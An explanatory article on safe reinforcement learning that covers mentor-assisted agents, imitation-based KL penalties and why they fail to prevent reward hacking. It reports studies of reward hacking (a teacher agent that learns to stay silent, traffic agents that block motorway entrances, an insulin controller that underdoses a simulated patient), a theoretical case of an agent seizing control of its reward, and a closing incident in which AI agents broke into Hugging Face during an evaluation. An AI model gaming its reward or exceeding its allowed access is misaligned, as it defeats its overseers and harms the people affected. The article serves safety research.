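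Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L = 1 and the states range from 0 to 1. A wrong action then carries a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average and 1 in 20,000 at most. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps can learn about no more than 1,000 sections. If it guesses in the rest, it is wrong on about 450,000 steps, and its chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

To rule out such cases, the researchers assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as the policies that brake below some distance and drive on above it. For such classes, they also require that the states not be too concentrated in any small region.

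A standard learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, and the agent looks for the nearest recorded state in which the mentor chose that action. If that state is too far away, the agent asks. Suppose the mentor braked 10 metres from an obstacle and drove on at 40 metres, and the agent's limit is 3 metres. At 12 metres, if the agent predicts that the mentor would brake, it brakes without asking, because the matching case is 2 metres away. If it predicts that the mentor would drive on, the matching case is 28 metres away, so it asks. PI-SRL would have looked for the nearest case, whatever the action. The agent also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk of each one.

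Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from survival to reward. They compare the agent and the mentor over separate runs from the same starting state, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps losing points relative to the mentor. If an agent can earn up to 1 point per step over T steps, an extra probability p of ruin lowers its expected total by at most about pT points. If p shrinks as the planned task gets longer, the agent's average loss per step can therefore approach zero.

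Ignoring constants and logarithms, both the total regret and the number of requests are at most

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of measurements that describe a state. With one measurement and a million steps, this is about 32,000, or 3% of the steps. With twelve measurements, as in the simulated helicopter task, it is about 590,000, or 59%. Reducing that share to 10% would take 10²⁶ steps. The guarantee holds for an infinite number of possible states, which Kosoy's does not, but it promises only to approach the mentor's performance. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as only barely sublinear when n is large.

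### When the assumptions fail

Kosoy's agent and both of Cohen and Hutter's methods need the truth to be on their lists. Suppose the ice in the earlier example breaks only under a heavy load, and none of the robot's models includes this possibility. After the mentor has crossed a few times with light parcels, all the remaining models predict that the ice will hold. The robot stops asking and falls through with its first heavy load. Its uncertainty was low because it measures only disagreement among the models on the list.

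A longer list makes this less likely, but it usually gives the true model a smaller share of the initial probability, which weakens the bounds. Cohen and Hutter suggest a list that includes every world a computer could simulate, but this makes the calculations intractable. Cohen and colleagues show that the imitator is computable if its list contains only programs that run in linear time, but they consider the assumption unrealistic in many settings because no program matches a real person exactly.

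Plaut and colleagues also require the agent to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. Without local generalization, even a simple class is not enough, because any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the agent would have to make no mistakes. In their example, a state is a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, the distance measure has to treat the two as very different. The 2025 algorithm needs exact distances, which amounts to detecting every unfamiliar situation perfectly. The researchers call this a major open problem and say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

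All these guarantees also depend on the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that matches the mentor may have the same chance. Cohen and Hutter argue that a mentor has an easier job than an overseer who blocks dangerous actions, because someone may avoid a complicated disaster without being able to recognise the steps that lead to it. This is an advantage, but the mentor must be able to act safely from wherever the agent hands over control, which may be a situation the mentor would never have got into. The mentor also has to be available at every step, which is difficult in long tasks because human supervision is expensive.

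Demonstrations can reduce the number of requests. Both of Cohen and Hutter's papers suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model starts with a higher probability. If the designer sets α to a hundredth of w, the imitator's bound is roughly proportional to 1/w⁴. Raising w from 0.0001 to 0.01 with early demonstrations would then reduce the bound by a factor of about 100 million. But demonstrations raise w only if the wrong models' predictions differ from the true model's during them. For example, a model that is wrong only about emergencies won't lose probability to the true model during ordinary driving, however long the demonstrations last.

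## Language models held close to an imitation of people

A language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities for that token are its policy. Developers first train the model to predict text that people wrote, which is behavioural cloning with very many demonstrators. They then train it with reinforcement learning. The reward may come from a second model that predicts which replies people prefer, or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

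Both kinds of reward are imperfect. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note that optimising a learned reward eventually makes a language model produce nonsense. This is reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward it receives but badly on what the designers wanted. Developers often try to prevent it with a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the imitator it started as.

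### How the penalty treats rare actions

For a single choice, the model maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

Here r is the reward, π is the model's policy, π₀ is the imitator, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form:

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, use the same solution for tasks with many steps, with an estimate of the future return in place of r(a).

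Suppose the imitator would take some action once in a million times, and its reward is 2 higher than any alternative's. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the action's odds by exp(2/0.1), or about 485 million, which raises its probability from 0.0001% to 99.8%. The divergence is about 13.8, so the penalty is 0.1 × 13.8, or about 1.4, which is less than the extra reward of 2.

The result is very sensitive to β. The same action would have a probability of 38% at β = 0.15 and about 2% at β = 0.2. The result also depends on how rarely the imitator would take the action. At β = 0.1, an action that the imitator would take once in a trillion times stays below 0.1%, and an action with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever reward it earns. The safety of the penalty therefore depends on how well the imitator estimates the probability of things that people would never do.

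### Why an imitator leaves the door open

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that these estimates will often be too high. Training an imitator reduces KL(people‖imitator), and the penalty limits KL(model‖imitator), but the model can still be far from people when both are small. For example, if people never press a certain button and the imitator presses it once in a thousand times, KL(people‖imitator) is only about 0.001. A model that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but KL(model‖people) is infinite.

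More data would help an imitator in familiar situations, but in a new situation even an ideal imitator has to leave some probability on acts that its demonstrators would never perform. Cohen and colleagues consider a Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of many candidate models of the demonstrators and gives more weight to those that fit the data. As in Cohen and Hutter's earlier work, each candidate has a twin that behaves identically until some event E first happens. The twin then does whatever earns the most reward, which an optimiser can exploit.

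The imitator initially gives each candidate a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the program that computes it. Adding the instruction to switch after E lengthens the program by Δ bits, so the switching version starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original and keeps that ratio until E happens.

Theorem 1 turns this into a limit on the penalty. Once E has happened for the first time, there is a policy that gets as close as desired to the highest achievable value and whose divergence from the imitator, in bits, is at most about

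d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ).

K(·) is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the function that scores the agent's history, v is the value to exceed, ξ is the probability the Bayesian model assigns to the history so far, and d is a small constant. If the total were 20 bits, the imitator would give the reward-maximising policy a probability of at least one in a million, as in the example above. A realistic total would be larger, perhaps 1,000 bits, for a penalty of about 69 at β = 0.1. But the agent incurs this penalty once and may collect extra reward on every later step.

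The bound does not depend on how careful the demonstrators were or how long the agent runs. The agent can imitate people without penalty until something simple and unprecedented happens, whether or not the agent caused it, and then switch to different behavior. More demonstrations leave fewer simple events that have never happened, but the improvement is extremely slow. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

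The theorem shows that such a policy exists close to the imitator, but not that training would find it. To conclude that the policy is dangerous, one must also assume that near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as the agent seizing control of its own reward. The imitator in the proof is Solomonoff induction, an idealisation that considers every computable model and that no real computer can run.

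Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. If total variation distance were limited to 1%, an agent could do something disastrous 1% of the time even if the reference perfectly imitated people who would never do it. A finite KL divergence prevents this because the agent cannot take any action to which the reference assigns zero probability.

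### A teacher who learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which mainly predicts text. They had it write a conversation between a teacher and a student, then trained an agent to play the teacher. Another model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the reference policy was Mixtral itself.

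The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token but could not find a good setting. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning. They therefore designed a policy with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is the unit of divergence with natural logarithms). A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the imitator would do in only one conversation out of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and 20 nats allows the same for something the imitator would do in one out of 485 million.

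With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the scoring model gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more of these replies into the conversation. It used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all its budget on the same strategy but could not keep the conversation silent throughout.

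GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly ignored remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the 10-nat teacher behaved less like a person than its budget suggests.

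Doubling the conversation length to 512 tokens with the same total budget halved the average divergence allowed per token. Even so, empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. A low average divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that a model still behaves like the imitation of people it was held close to.

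The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. Rudeness from a teacher is also much less serious than a catastrophe, and a designer could fix this problem by giving empty replies a score of zero. The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can push an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour with little KL divergence from it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test the claim that strategies with near-maximal reward are generally simple.

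### An imitator that abstains

As a remedy, they propose using the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the reference. This imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. By Theorem 4, if the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, any policy within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that KL divergence of the demonstrator.

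The proof takes one line, because lowering a reference probability can only increase the divergence. For instance, if the demonstrator turns left 70% of the time and the imitator's minimum is 50%, a policy that always turns left has a divergence of 0.69 from the imitator but only 0.36 from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never turn right, the imitator gives that action a probability of zero, so no finite divergence budget allows it.

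There may be no policy that stays within the divergence budget. If the imitator's probabilities add up to only 0.7 at each step, any policy that always acts has a divergence of at least 0.36 per step and exhausts a budget of 20 nats after 56 steps. The agent must therefore be able to decline to act, and someone must be available to act in its place. In theory the need for help eventually fades, but Cohen and colleagues concede that the continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

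They also have no practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model, so they could not test the remedy. They think a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. A model limited to what people might do is also unlikely to reach the best possible performance, and they expect it to be "decently" superhuman at most.

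### A reference that is confidently wrong

An imitator can also leave too little probability on unfamiliar actions. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in simulated robots. The reference policies were neural networks that predicted the mean and variance of a normal distribution over actions in each state. Away from the demonstrations, the variance collapsed towards zero, because training had only rewarded the network for fitting the demonstrated states. It should have grown there, since the network had no evidence about what the demonstrator would do.

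If the learner and the reference have the same variance σ₀², the divergence between them is

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²),

where μ and μ₀ are their mean actions. For a difference of 0.5, the divergence is 1.25 when the variance is 0.1, but 125 when the variance is 0.001. The force pulling the learner back towards the reference also grows a hundredfold. In an unfamiliar state, the learner therefore gets an enormous push towards an action that is little better than a guess.

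To isolate this effect, Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference's mean actions at a level that achieved 60% of the best performance and changed only the variance. As they reduced it, the penalty and the updates grew extremely large, and learning slowed or collapsed. At even smaller variances, the numbers became too large for the computer to handle.

The researchers replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. On a task in which a simulated hand opens a door, the new method reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 steps, while a leading alternative needed four times as many. In a further test on the door, the references had the same mean actions and differed only in their variances. The learner succeeded almost every time with variances from the Gaussian process, but at most 20% of the time with variances from neural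 networks, even though the researchers kept those above a minimum. The main drawback was the extra computation, which with 15,000 recorded steps lengthened each round of training on one walking task from 12 seconds to about 47.

These results measure learning, not safety. The remedy also encourages the robot to explore where no demonstration shows what is safe, because a reference that is uncertain in unfamiliar states imposes only a weak penalty there. The pessimistic imitator instead responds to such uncertainty by asking for help. The robot's exploration is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real machine it would need a separate safeguard. The mathematics also concerns continuous actions, so it does not apply directly to language models, which choose from a finite list of tokens.

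### Penalising where the agent ends up

Small changes to individual actions can add up to a large change in what happens. Laidlaw and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that controls a simulated patient's insulin. The reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the program learns to give slightly less. Each dose is close to what the original policy would have given, so a penalty on changes to individual actions stays small, even though the patient's blood glucose moves far outside the healthy range over time.

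They propose penalising changes in the occupancy measure instead, which is the share of time (discounted for later steps) that a policy spends in each combination of state and action. They also replace KL divergence with χ² divergence, which charges much more for things that the original policy almost never does. Let r be the correlation between the flawed reward and the true one under the original policy. Measured in standard deviations under that policy, the improvement in true reward is at least

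(1/r) · (G − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

where G is the improvement in the flawed reward. With r = 0.8, G = 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5. If χ² rises to 4 for the same G, the bound falls to −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the original. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on individual actions can give a guarantee of this kind in general.

The table shows the true reward in four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, a few automated cars earned reward for the average speed of all vehicles, and without a penalty they learned to block the motorway's entrances. The pandemic task's reward ignored the political damage from lockdowns. For the chatbot, a small model of human preferences supplied the training reward, and a larger one supplied the true reward.

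| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Either penalty prevented the worst failures. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the policy performed about as well as it had at the start under the penalty on actions, but improved substantially under the penalty on occupancy. These results are for the best penalty weight in each case, which the researchers identified using the true reward, so a designer without the true reward would need another way to choose the weight. The occupancy penalty is also harder to compute because it needs a second network to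 estimate how the visited states differ.

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, so only the switch from KL to χ² matters. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million action, the new penalty at a weight of 0.1 would be about 100 instead of 1.4, and the model would avoid the action. At a weight below about 0.002, however, the model would still take it. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between actions and states to become important for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, where one unusual command can change everything that follows.

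### What recent training recipes do

Many training recipes published in 2025 and 2026 weaken the KL penalty or drop it. GRPO, a common starting point, generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It normally includes a KL penalty, but *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that DAPO, an influential variant from 2025, removed it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a language model of the same name, calls the removal a common practice. Its stated reasons are that the model can then change more freely and that training remained stable without over-optimising the reward.

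Some developers vary the penalty by subject. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty or none at all can improve results in mathematics, while other domains benefit from different strengths. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics, dropped the penalty because a second copy of the model would not fit in memory.

The case for dropping the penalty is strongest in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and a strange line of reasoning harms nobody. *ARMOR* (2026) also reports that too strong a penalty suppresses the exploration that learning requires. However, stable training on problems with checkable answers is weak evidence of how safely a model will act once it has tools.

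Keeping the KL penalty may not achieve much either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 on a model whose reward came from another language model. Reward hacking, as assessed by a stronger model, was similar at every weight and without any penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from steering training towards policies for which small changes hardly affect the reward, arguing that the reward is more accurate there. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction.

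The penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the usual way of estimating the penalty in GRPO gives a biased gradient, so training pushes the model in a slightly different direction than the formula implies. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers corrected for this bias.

Some training recipes keep a KL term but measure it from something other than an imitation of people. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty when rewards were rare. The penalty was measured from a recent copy of the learner, so it kept training stable without tying the model to human behaviour. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses KL divergence to pull a single model towards several specialists already trained with reinforcement learning. If a specialist has learned to exploit its reward, a model kept close to it would learn to do the same.

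Even without a fixed reference, GRPO and its variants discourage large changes in any one update, but small changes accumulate. If each update could raise an action's probability by at most 20%, 76 updates could take it from one in a million to near certainty. Developers of models trained this way have to rely on the reward, or on safeguards outside the model, to prevent this drift.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published reports on the incident in August. Initial training on human text was evidently not enough to prevent the attack, but the attack alone is not evidence that a weak or missing KL penalty caused it.
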